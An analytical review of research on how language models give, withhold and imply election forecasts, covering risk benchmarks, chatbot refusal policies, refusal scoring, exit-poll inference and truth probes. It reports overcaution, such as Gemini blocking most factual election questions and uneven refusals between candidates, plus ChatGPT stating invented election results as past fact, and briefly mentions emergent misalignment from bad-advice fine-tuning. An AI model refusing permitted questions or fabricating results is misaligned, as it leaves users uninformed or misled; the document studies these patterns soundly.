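If a prompt states that a bet has a 50% chance of winning and the model accepts those odds, a change in its choice must come from something other than its forecast. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) used bets of this kind in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* to compare abstract gambles with gambles that had stated consequences or realistic settings.

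Their basic test offers a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which are worthless outside the game, and a smaller number of tokens for certain. The researchers varied the certain amount from 5 to 15 to find where the model stopped gambling. A model that chooses by average payoff alone will switch at about 10 tokens, and a cautious one will switch at a lower amount.

Newer models were generally steadier. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 switched at almost exactly the same point across 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 versions with an extra sentence. Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Its switching point varied by 0.86 tokens across the rewrites, even after the researchers set aside the most variable fifth of them. It also differed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the certain amounts appeared together or in separate prompts. (Mikaelson and colleagues at one point call Opus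 5 "substantially more stable", but the figures measure spread, so they show the opposite.)

In another version, the prompt described the tokens as determining how much computing power an AI received, how strongly its developers would steer it towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a person got. Twenty of the 42 usable comparisons showed a reliable change, and the model became more cautious in 18 of those. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of the consequences. Larger sums had a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average payoff for certainty when bets averaged $10, and about 24% when they averaged $10 million.

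The realistic cases covered 13 decisions, such as choosing a crop or investing a pension fund. Most of the models compared still chose the higher average payoff, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the 13. In the pension case, it worked out that the riskier fund had the higher average return but recommended the safer one, explaining that a shortfall would hurt retired teachers who couldn't make up the loss. That explanation may not reveal how it reached the decision, but it is a good reason to choose the safer fund. A realistic setting can give a model such a reason to choose differently, while the word "hypothetically" can't.

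The steadiness of the other models may not carry over to political forecasts. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they increasingly apply the rule of choosing the option with the larger average payoff. Among replies that followed this rule, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also found that answers varied more when the prompt left open whether the model should maximise a quantity or show restraint. A forecast has a clear aim, which should reduce that variation. But there is no comparable formula for predicting an election, so the model still has to decide how much weight to give polls, precedent and recent news.

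Mikaelson and colleagues write that it is unclear what it means for a model to "treat a task as 'real'", and they take no position on whether any model believed that its choices had consequences. Their realistic cases contain more detail than the abstract bets, but all of them reach the model as text in a prompt. A direct question about the Senate and a version labeled hypothetical also reach the model as text. These experiments can't show that models distinguish real questions from hypothetical ones, so they don't support the explanation that the label makes a model more candid because it stops treating the question as real.

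A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many of the bets that the researchers left it out of their main comparison. Opus 5 had refused none of its 17,750 prompts. In one case, an AI had to choose between a fixed level of independence from human review and a gamble on a higher or lower level. Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the fixed level first, although the options and odds were the same. The refusals came from a safety filter that returned no explanation, so the researchers couldn't find out why the order mattered so much.

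## Which political forecasts models decline to give

A hypothetical framing can elicit a withheld forecast only when a model declines the direct question. In 2024, Google's Gemini declined almost every question about elections, and ChatGPT declined some. By the 2026 US midterms, both would name a likely winner, at least when a user pressed them, so there were far fewer withheld forecasts for a hypothetical framing to elicit.

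### From blocking elections to answering about them

Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict Gemini's responses to election-related queries. *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* (Field) reported in March 2024 that the limits were already in force in the United States and India, and 9to5Google reported that they would cover elections around the world. When users asked Gemini to predict a winner, it replied that it was "still learning how to answer this question" and suggested trying Google Search. Google said it had imposed the limits out of "an abundance of caution". It later applied similar limits to other products, including the AI summaries in its search results.

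These limits covered a whole topic rather than just forecasts. *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks* (Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen, 2024) tested chatbots on 100 questions about the UK general election of July 2024, all with verifiable answers, such as how many seats the House of Commons has. Perplexity answered all 100, ChatGPT 99 and Gemini 10. A filter that blocks so many factual questions will block forecasts too, but these refusals don't show how the underlying model would have handled forecasts.

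OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse requests for the results of unfinished elections after the chatbot named winners of votes that hadn't happened yet. A month before the UK vote, Sky News journalists asked it, "Who won the UK general election 2024?" It replied that Labour had won a significant victory, according to Newsio's *ChatGPT tells users Labour has already won the election* (2024), a reprint of the Sky report. A second Newsio report gives the invented result as 467 seats for Labour, 101 for the Conservatives and 46 for the Liberal Democrats. ChatGPT also named Joe Biden as the winner over Donald Trump in that November's US election.

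Labour did win, with 411 seats to the Conservatives' 121 and the Liberal Democrats' 72. As a forecast, ChatGPT's answer was right about the winner but well off on the seats. However, ChatGPT didn't present it as a forecast or indicate that the text was made up. A question in the past tense, like a narrative prompt, calls for text written as if the event had already happened.

OpenAI's change seems to have blocked at least one legitimate question about expectations. In the test by Simon and colleagues, ChatGPT refused only once, when asked whether the Conservatives were expected to do better than at the previous election. It replied, "Sorry, I don't have information about the results of that election", the exact message Sky News had reported after the change. ChatGPT correctly answered a similar question about Labour. A crude filter that reacts to certain phrases could produce this difference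 without any preference between the parties, but one pair of questions isn't enough to tell whether it did.

Two products that share a model can also treat the same question differently, so a refusal in an app does not necessarily come from the underlying model. Microsoft's Copilot ran on the technology behind ChatGPT, yet Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* found a stark difference between them on five false claims about elections. Copilot debunked four and declined to address the fifth, recommending local election authorities instead. Google's AI Overview gave no answer to any of the five.

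*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in a quick test that, by June 2026, Gemini and Google's chat-style search, AI Mode, were responding to election queries. Google's default search still left out AI content on elections. In September, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced that Google was adding official voting information and live Associated Press results to Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews.

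OpenAI made a similar change. Starting on Election Day 2024, ChatGPT told people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. OpenAI (2024) counted about 2 million responses with that message over two days. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT shows the Associated Press's live vote counts once polls close.

None of these 2026 policies contains a rule on forecasts, and neither does Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). They cover voting information, deception, campaigning and political neutrality. Bernard points out that OpenAI and Anthropic now mark a model down in their bias tests if it declines to discuss certain political topics. A model could still decline to give a forecast because of its training, but a refusal in 2026 is probably not due to a published ban on forecasting.

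### Ten chatbots call the midterms

The most direct evidence that current products will forecast an election is Wheeler's informal test of 19 October 2026. He asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Mistral, Perplexity, Meta's chatbot and Qwen which party would win the House, which would win the Senate, and how many governors each party would have. He told them to consult polls, betting markets and his own election model first, then give one answer to each question without hedging, and all ten complied.

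All ten chatbots correctly predicted that Democrats would win both chambers, but they all underestimated the number of Democratic governors. Their predictions ranged from 24 to 27, and the party ended up with 30.

Wheeler himself gives the chatbots' agreement little weight, calling it "one opinion in ten costumes" because they had all drawn on the same few websites. Requiring a single answer also hides the probability behind it. A model that gives Democrats a 55% chance and one that gives them 95% both answer "Democrats".

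The same problem affects the second round, in which Wheeler withheld the polls and six of the ten models predicted a Republican Senate. Their estimates of the Democrats' chances might have fallen sharply, or only from 55% to 45%. Either way, the prediction was reasonable for a model with old information. PBS News said on election night that a Democratic Senate had "seemed unlikely earlier this year" because the seats up for election favoured Republicans.

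The test shows that none of the ten products had a firm block on election forecasts like Gemini's in 2024, but it doesn't show how often they would decline an ordinary direct question. Wheeler insisted on an answer, which may have overcome some reluctance, an effect people usually credit to hypothetical framing. Attack of the Fanboy's *Trump’s Truth Social AI picks Democrat* describes a second informal test, in which a YouTube creator asked eight AI systems to guess the winner of the 2028 presidential election. Even the one on Donald Trump's own social network picked a Democrat, but the invitation to guess probably also made an answer easier to get.

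There is far more data on a related question, which is whether models will match a candidate to a voter's priority. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* had collected 274,931 AI responses by the start of November. Each day it described a voter's priority to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked which candidate fitted it best. The models regularly named someone, and on 42% of identical questions at least one of the four named a different candidate from the others. In 2024, by contrast, Gemini's standard refusal covered "elections and political figures" and OpenAI tried to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates even to users who asked. The comparison isn't exact, because matching a candidate to a stated priority is milder than recommending one. Voting Monitor also takes its answers from the models behind the free chatbots, so it may miss filters in the apps.

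The site shows these choices beside polls and market odds, but they are not forecasts, because nobody asked the models who would win. In the race for governor of Alaska, the models chose the Democrat about 49% of the time when betting markets gave him an 87.5% chance of winning. In Iowa's Senate race, they favoured the Republican, Ashley Hinson, by 11 points. Josh Turek beat her, but that does not mean the models made a forecasting error.

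Models still decline some political questions despite the change in company policy. In 2026 studies, Gemini often refused short Swiss ballot questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left some answers missing, but those questions asked for political stances, not forecasts. The clearest recent case involving forecasts is in Lu, where two DeepSeek models left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered. Lu attributes this to censorship in DeepSeek's official API, the service through which other programs send prompts to the models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a researcher could run them elsewhere and see whether the refusals disappear. DeepSeek's chatbot did give Wheeler a forecast for the American midterms, so it seems to avoid a topic that is sensitive in China rather than forecasting in general.

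### Declining for Harris, answering for Trump

A model can also treat two candidates in the same election differently. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (February 2026) used answers from a larger survey of models, collected almost daily during the 2024 campaign. Researchers asked the models what percentage of voters would tell exit pollsters that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris, and asked the same about Donald Trump.

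The researchers had to leave out Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4 for Harris, but only Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4 for Trump. Some of these models may not have refused, because the researchers also dropped models whose replies they couldn't convert into percentages. They do report that Gemini 1.0 Pro consistently refused the Harris question. The same model with internet access gave usable answers that were among the closest to the polls, so adding a search tool seems to have changed whether the model answered.

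Claude 3 Haiku began its refusal by saying it would not predict "the results of hypothetical exit poll questions", although the prompt had not called the question hypothetical. Haiku treated the question being hypothetical as a reason to decline, which counts somewhat against the idea that the word makes a model more willing to answer. Anthropic released Haiku in March 2024, four months before Harris became a candidate, so a question about how voters would see her in that year's exit polls may have looked more speculative than one about Trump, though this is only a guess.

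All nine models that answered about Harris overestimated her favourability. Their median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 percentage points above the average of five polls, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted well above 80%. The errors for Trump were mostly between 5 and 10 points. Their predictions for him were too low compared with Gallup and Quinnipiac, and too high compared with the other three polls.

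Could the missing models explain the error? Suppose the nine averaged 60% and the polls 47.5%. For all twelve models to average 47.5%, the three missing ones would have needed to average

(12 × 47.5 − 9 × 60) / 3 = 10%

No plausible forecast for Harris was that low, so selective refusal can't explain most of the overestimate. The benchmark might explain a little of it, since the polls ran from July to October and sampled adults, registered voters or likely voters, while the prompt asked about people who had voted.

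The researchers offer several explanations, including skewed training data and the shorter history of coverage of Harris as a candidate. They also suggest that safety training may have pushed the answers towards predictions that seemed less risky or more socially acceptable. If so, the direct answers were distorted, and another framing might have produced better ones. The researchers used only one framing, so they couldn't test this.

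One-sided refusals can bias a set of forecasts even if each forecast matches the model's actual estimate. For example, a model might estimate the Democrats' chances at 70% in ten Senate races and 30% in ten others, averaging 50%. If it declines to forecast five of the races where its estimate is 30%, the average of its remaining forecasts is (10 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.3) / 15, or about 57%. A reader who saw only those forecasts would overestimate the chances the model assigns to Democrats overall.

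### Scoring the questions a model skips

Refusals also complicate any comparison of accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 political questions when a user asks directly, with a Brier score of 0.12. With a hypothetical label it gives the same 60 answers and adds 40 more, which score 0.22. Its overall score with the label is

0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.16

The label seems to have made the model worse, although no answer changed.

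A researcher might instead score each refusal as a 50% forecast, which earns 0.25. The direct score is then 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.172, and the label seems to have made the model better. The result depends entirely on what the researcher does with the 40 refusals:

| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Direct question | Hypothetical label | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the direct score | 0.12 | 0.16 | Direct |
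| Score each as a 50% forecast | 0.172 | 0.16 | Hypothetical |
| Compare only the 60 shared questions | 0.12 | 0.12 | Neither |
| Score the source that the user turns to instead, at 0.15 | 0.132 | 0.16 | Direct |

Comparing the shared questions is still the fair test of the label. The other rows help show whether the user ends up better informed. Scoring a refusal at 0.25 assumes that the user has no other information. But models often suggest other sources when they refuse, and a user who follows the suggestion to a good forecasting site may find a better forecast than the model would have given. Here the extra answers help only users whose alternative would score worse than 0.22.

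How refusals are scored matters even when they are rare. DeepSeek v3 had a Brier score of 0.1799 on the political questions in Lu's main set. If the nine questions it skipped were among the 112 political ones and the score covers the other 103, counting each refusal as a 50% forecast would raise the score to 0.1855. If those nine were about rare events, such as an invasion within a few months, and none of them happened, a forecast of 3% for each would instead lower the score to 0.1655. The 0.02 gap between these two scores is close to the 0.03 by which the average model's score worsened on these questions when it wrote stories.

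### Should a chatbot decline?

The strongest reason for models to decline a political forecast is that it could influence voters. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the models persuade because they supply factual claims and are "just good clear explainers". If a chatbot gives a forecast as confidently as it gives a polling station's opening hours, users may trust both equally. Supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win, or to lose, might then not bother to vote. And if millions of people consult chatbots that read the same websites, those chatbots will give them the same wrong answers, as all ten of Wheeler's did on governors.

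Chatbots' errors about elections give developers another reason for caution. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, despite OpenAI's partnership for reliable voting information. The evaluation company Forum AI judged 90% of chatbot answers about the midterms to be materially flawed, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, which was written by one of Forum AI's experts. These tests suggest that forecasts for obscure local races deserve much less trust than forecasts of who will control Congress. They are weak evidence about the congressional forecasts themselves, which draw on widely published polls and market odds.

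Outdated information is a more specific risk for forecasts, but models can reduce it by searching the web instead of refusing to answer. Anthropic tested its models with more than 600 prompts about the midterms and found that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Each model still answered roughly 30 to 50 prompts from memory. Wheeler's second round shows how outdated information can affect a Senate forecast. If a model can't search, it could say when its information ends, or decline to forecast in that case only.

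One argument against declining is that election forecasts are already public. Anyone can look up the odds on Metaculus or a betting market, so a refusal withholds them only from people who rely on the chatbot. Declining doesn't guarantee neutrality either, because refusals have been uneven in practice. ChatGPT discussed Labour's prospects but not the Conservatives', and Haiku would estimate Trump's favourability but not Harris's. Users can easily mistake such gaps for partisanship, whatever their cause. Bernard doubts that refusing to discuss politics is a sign of bias at all, which seems right for a model that declines every election question.

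A refusal may also fail to prevent the forecast, because a user who can't get a probability can ask for a fictional scene in a newsroom on election night. Lu's results suggest that the forecast in that scene will usually be less accurate than a direct answer, and it will probably lack the sources and warnings that a direct answer could include. A company that worries about influence would do better to have its chatbot give a dated probability and say where it came from. The one-word call that Wheeler demanded is more likely to mislead a voter, because it makes a 55% chance look like a certainty.

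## Election forecasts inferred from indirect questions

In 2024, many models that refused to say who would win the US presidential election still predicted how voters would answer an exit poll, a survey of people leaving polling stations. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used these predictions to work out which result each model implicitly forecast. A single model's answers often implied different winners.

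The researchers wrote 573 questions and put each in 22 ways, which made more than 12,000 prompts. They sent most of these to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024 and collected over 16 million responses, according to *Peering inside political AI*, a summary from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Eight of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no internet access. Perplexity's model searched the web, and the other three were offline models the researchers had given a search tool. All the prompts went through APIs, so the study can't show how the chatbot apps behaved.

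Some of the questions were direct, such as "Who will be the winner of the 2024 US presidential election?" When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how men and women would split between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, it replied that it couldn't accurately predict vote percentages. But on 23 September it predicted that 42% of voters would tell exit pollsters they had a favourable opinion of Harris and 51% an unfavourable one. The researchers asked 41 exit poll questions like this, each about voters as a whole and separately about people who voted for Harris, for Trump and for Joe Biden, who had left the race two days before the daily queries began.

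### From exit polls to vote shares

Suppose only A and B are running. A model predicts that 40% of A's voters and 70% of B's voters will call the economy poor, and that 52% of all voters will. The figure for all voters must be an average of the two groups, weighted by their size. If A's share of the vote is w, then

0.40w + 0.70(1 − w) = 0.52

w = (0.70 − 0.52) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.6

The three predictions are consistent only if A wins 60% of the vote and B wins 40%, although nobody asked the model about the result. This inference applies the expected evidence rule from the discussion of probability theory in reverse to find a missing probability.

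Now suppose the model predicts 35% for all voters and its other two predictions stay the same. No mixture of a group at 40% and a group at 70% can average 35%. The formula gives A 117% of the vote and B −17%, so the three predictions contradict each other whatever the election result.

For a yes-or-no question, some vote shares will fit exactly whenever the overall figure lies between the figures for the two groups, so an exact fit is little evidence that the model is consistent. Questions with more options are a harder test because the same vote shares must fit every answer. One in the study asked whether voters felt enthusiastic, satisfied, dissatisfied or angry about the federal government.

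Cen and colleagues solved the equation for three groups (Harris, Trump and Biden voters), pooling the answers from every day up to the election. This assumes that nobody voted for anyone else, which was nearly true, and that the model's implied forecast stayed the same from July to November. The second assumption is less safe, because the exit poll answers of several Claude and GPT models changed abruptly on 3 September without any model update that the researchers could identify. However, most of the changes they examined closely were small changes in phrasing.

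### What GPT-4o's answers implied

The paper discusses GPT-4o in most detail. When the researchers compared only Harris and Trump voters, questions about issues tended to favor Harris, while questions about the federal government, the candidates and whether life would be better for the next generation tended to favor Trump. When they included Biden's voters, questions about education, immigration and climate change favored the Democrats, and questions about feelings toward the federal government and Harris favored Trump.

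The division between topics isn't entirely clear. MIT CSAIL puts taxes and inflation on Trump's side, but the paper describes issue questions in general as favouring Harris. Its list of exit poll questions has none on inflation. Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 percentage points, so a very accurate model would have implied a nearly even split on every question.

Some of GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent with any possible vote shares. Its estimate of the share of all voters who expected the next generation to have a better life was lower than its estimates for Harris, Trump and Biden voters, like the 35% in the example. Cen and colleagues point out this contradiction but still list the question among those that favour Trump. They could do so because their main method finds the best fit without negative vote shares, then rescales the result to 100%. In the example, this would give A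 the entire vote, so contradictory answers can produce a forecast of a landslide. The researchers also tried a stricter version that discards any question that produces a negative share.

The treatment of Biden's voters could matter even more. The paper describes leaving them out either by solving the equation with only Harris and Trump voters, or by solving it with all three groups, deleting Biden's share and rescaling the rest. Suppose the three-way solution is 20% for Harris, 40% for Biden and 40% for Trump. The two Democrats together lead Trump 60% to 40%, but deleting Biden's share puts Trump ahead of Harris 67% to 33%. Harris and Biden voters would probably answer most questions alike, so their answers give little basis for dividing the Democratic share between them. That nearly arbitrary division can decide the winner under the second method.

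### Did GPT-4o have a forecast to reveal?

If GPT-4o's exit poll answers revealed a forecast that it would not state, every question should have implied roughly the same vote shares. Some variation is inevitable, because small errors in the answers can cause large errors in the vote shares. An error of two points in the overall figure shifts the implied vote by about two points when the two candidates' voters differ by 90 points on a question, about seven points when they differ by 30, and 20 points when they differ by 10. The two groups might hardly differ on military service, so a question about it would be almost useless for estimating the vote.

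Questions about the candidates should be the most reliable, since nearly all of a candidate's voters like that candidate and few of the opponent's do. But GPT-4o's answers to these questions look the strangest. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, which analyses the same dataset, reports that GPT-4o predicted a favourability above 80% for Harris. If 95% of her voters and 5% of Trump's had a favourable opinion of her, 80% overall would imply that she wins (80 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 83%, of the vote. That forecast is absurd and hard to reconcile with the finding that answers to questions about Harris pointed to a Trump win.

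Cen and colleagues suggest that the questions themselves shape what a model appears to believe. On this view, GPT-4o had no settled forecast and assumed a different electorate when asked about climate change than when asked about the government. Their method fits this explanation, because they put each question to the model separately. Filbry and colleagues found that newer models also contradict themselves far more when they can't see their other answers.

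But the method could produce the same pattern even from a model with a firm forecast. Suppose a model expects a tie. It remembers polls in which 70% of Americans were dissatisfied with the government, so it gives 70% for all voters. For Trump's voters it guesses 90%. Harris was vice president, so it assumes that her voters are mostly content and guesses 40%, when the right figure is 50%. The implied vote for Trump is

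(0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60

With the right figure for Harris's voters, the inferred result would have been 50%. Trump's 20-point lead comes entirely from a stereotype about her supporters, and the model's forecast of a tie had no effect on any of the three answers. A stereotype that understated how much Harris voters care about another issue could shift the result the other way, so errors of this kind might well vary by topic.

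The data were also noisy. The researchers told the models to answer in 100 words or fewer, and they cut off replies after 128 tokens. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then extracted the percentages from the text, and the researchers sometimes replaced unusable figures with zero. Asking daily did little to average out such errors, because the offline models often repeated the same figures for days, and GPT-4o's prediction of Trump's favourability never changed.

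The evidence suggests that the method did not accurately measure a single hidden forecast. GPT-4o may have had no forecast, the method may be unable to recover one, or both, and the evidence doesn't show which. Researchers could test the method on models that also answer the direct question. If a model's direct answers are stable but its exit poll answers imply different winners depending on the topic, the problem is with the method.

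### Elections with simulated voters

Another indirect method uses role prompts. A researcher describes many imaginary voters, has a model answer as each of them, and adds up the votes. The totals depend heavily on the details of the procedure. *FlockVote* (2025) simulated the seven swing states of 2024, all of which Trump won. Republicans led in five states when GPT-4o played the voters, and in six with one version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max. With another version of Qwen-Max, Democrats led in five. With Claude, Republicans led by almost 36 points in Arizona, which Trump won by between five and six points.

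*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) varied how much of each simulated voter's description was written by a model. The more the model wrote, the further left the simulated electorate moved, until Democrats carried every state. The election was the same in every version, so the amount of model-written description must have caused the shift. This is fairly clear evidence that an indirect method can itself create a forecast, and suggests that adding realistic detail to a role prompt may make the forecast worse.

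In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), a simulation of the 2025 South Korean presidential election correctly picked Lee Jae-myung as the winner but gave him 61.3% of the vote, when he actually received 49.4%. The same system, applied to the 2017 election, gave Ahn Cheol-soo 0.9%, when he had received 21.4%. A model may correctly predict which candidate a typical voter of some age and region would prefer, but not how many voters in that group would choose someone else. If 60% of a group supports Lee and the model has every member vote for the group's most likely choice, Lee gets 100% of the group's votes.

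*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing direct and indirect methods. It reports both the votes of simulated Czech citizens in the 2021 parliamentary election and the result a model gives when asked directly. The simulated totals from GPT-4o models were about as accurate as late polls. But the election took place well before those models' training data ended, so they may have memorized the result.

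### When the user names a party

Cen and colleagues also tested what happens when a user begins with "I am a Republican" or "I am a Democrat". They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between lists. GPT-4o's answers changed more when users stated a party than when they stated a race or gender. Its answers to users who stated nothing were slightly closer to its answers to Republicans than to Democrats. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive overall.

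This doesn't show that naming a party changed a forecast, because the comparison covered questions about issues, candidates and election events but not the predictions or the exit polls. The measure also can't distinguish a change in substance from a change in emphasis. On health care, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer to a Republican covered much the same disputes as its answer to a Democrat, but gave more space to Republican priorities. MIT CSAIL lists exit poll predictions among the answers that identity cues changed, but doesn't give the size of the effect.

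*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports a study in which 160 Americans used their real accounts to ask ChatGPT the same political questions in the last days before the midterms, twice with its memory of their past chats switched on and twice with it off. The repeated runs let the researchers subtract ordinary variation and measure the gap between the two conditions. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a statistically significant but very small shift. Two AI judges found an outright voting recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for advice.

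Those questions asked about candidates' positions, the administration and how to vote, not about who would win. If forecasts moved by a similar amount, the effect would be too small to matter much to someone who wanted to know the likely winner. But the results are preliminary, and a stated party is a stronger cue than a remembered chat.

### Newer models and later elections

The 2024 study used only models released before July of that year, so none were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. A reasoning model might apply the constraint that its figure for all voters must lie between its figures for each candidate's supporters, at least when given all the questions together.

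In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested more directly whether a model's answers come from a single underlying estimate. They gave nine models cases involving screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including a probability, a yes-or-no decision and several bets. They then used some of the answers to infer one number, the model's apparent degree of belief, and tried to predict the remaining answers from it.

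For the most capable models, predictions based on a single hidden number worked well. They ranked cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the field and the type of answer, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the weaker models, a single number explained much less.

The experiment also varied the framing of equivalent decisions. A model might be told to act if the event's chance was above 20%, or be offered a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Anyone maximising the average payoff would make the same decision in both cases. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models the paper shows in detail, had almost no such framing effect.

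For the best models, the stated probability alone captured over 90% of the information available from all the other answers. If this holds for elections, inferring a strong model's forecast adds little when the model will state one. An indirect question would help only if the model refuses or gives a deliberately vague answer. Smolin and Wilder didn't include elections or any topic that models have been trained to avoid, so their results can't show how often models respond in those ways.

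*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test that could detect a withheld forecast. If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its actions, the actions should contain no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model says 50% for every Senate race, but its exit poll answers imply higher vote shares for the candidates who go on to win. The exit poll answers would contain information that the direct answers left out, which would be good evidence of a withheld forecast. A single presidential election can't provide this evidence, but a few election years of Senate and governor races might.

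Even a capable model may not have the same forecast every time. When Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write out their reasoning before giving a probability, about half of the variation in the models' answers to the same case came from which line of reasoning they happened to write. A model that reaches 60% in one chat and 75% in another may be consistent within each, and the question of which figure is its real forecast may have no answer. The average over many runs is probably the most useful figure.

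*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a system that repeats the same questions every week and tracks refusals. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, and its refusals returned to normal a week later. A researcher who asked a model the direct question one week and the hypothetical version the next could mistake a temporary change like this for an effect of the wording.

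That system tracks responses on a broad range of social topics, and Voting Monitor's 2026 data concern which candidate suits a voter, so neither repeats the exit poll inference. The LLM Election Observatory, a 2026 project that *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) cites, may include a repeat. Repeating the inference would be more informative now than in 2024. All ten chatbots in Wheeler's test named a winner for the House and Senate, so researchers could compare the vote shares implied by a model's exit poll answers with the forecast it gives when asked directly.

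## Whether a role or a story changes what a model represents as true

Suppose a model playing a veteran Republican pollster gives Democrats a 45% chance of winning the Senate. The reply doesn't show whether the role changed the model's own estimate or 45% is only what such a pollster would say. The exit poll inference couldn't settle this kind of question, because it also relied on the model's text. With open-weight models, researchers can also record the numbers a model computes while producing its answer.

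### How a truth probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A truth probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built probes for several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. They worked in three steps:

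1. They gave the model true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded the activations at the final full stop.
2. They fitted a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum was high for true statements and low for false ones.
3. They applied the same weights to statements that they hadn't used for the fitting.

If h is the list of activations, μ is the average list and w is the list of weights, the probe's estimate that a statement is true is

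p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If a statement had only two activations, which differed from the average by 1.2 and −0.5, and the probe's weights were 2 and 1, the weighted sum would be 1.9 and p would be 0.87. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false statement higher.

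A probe finds something that correlates with truth in its training statements, but this may not be truth itself. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities. In some early layers, the probes scored close to 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", apparently because they had picked up the form of the sentence. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms, but truth was still harder to read when the model had to work it out in several steps, for example by counting how many cities on a list are in Germany. A forecast also has to be worked out, so it may be harder to read than a stored fact.

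In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe only to predict which of two tasks a model would choose, but it also separated true statements from false ones.

### Models that play Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to study role-play in Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They chose 15 personas from past eras. Ten were historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they compared false statements the persona would have believed (for Darwin, that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves) with false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected.

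The researchers rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers written in character raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In Llama, this raised the score by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them. A more intensive kind of character training produced an increase of 0.12. The three kinds of training ranked in the same order for Qwen.

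However, the false beliefs of the past scored 0.43 after the persona training, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. In Llama's activations, these false beliefs thus scored well above ordinary falsehoods before any role-play began. This fits the researchers' warning that the probe may partly track how plausible or likely a statement sounds.

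A chatbot user would normally set up a role with a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the experiment, a prompt describing the character shifted how the model represented false statements. For all 15 personas, those the persona would have believed moved toward true relative to those it would have rejected. But the shift was small, and the believed statements stayed outside the range of true statements.

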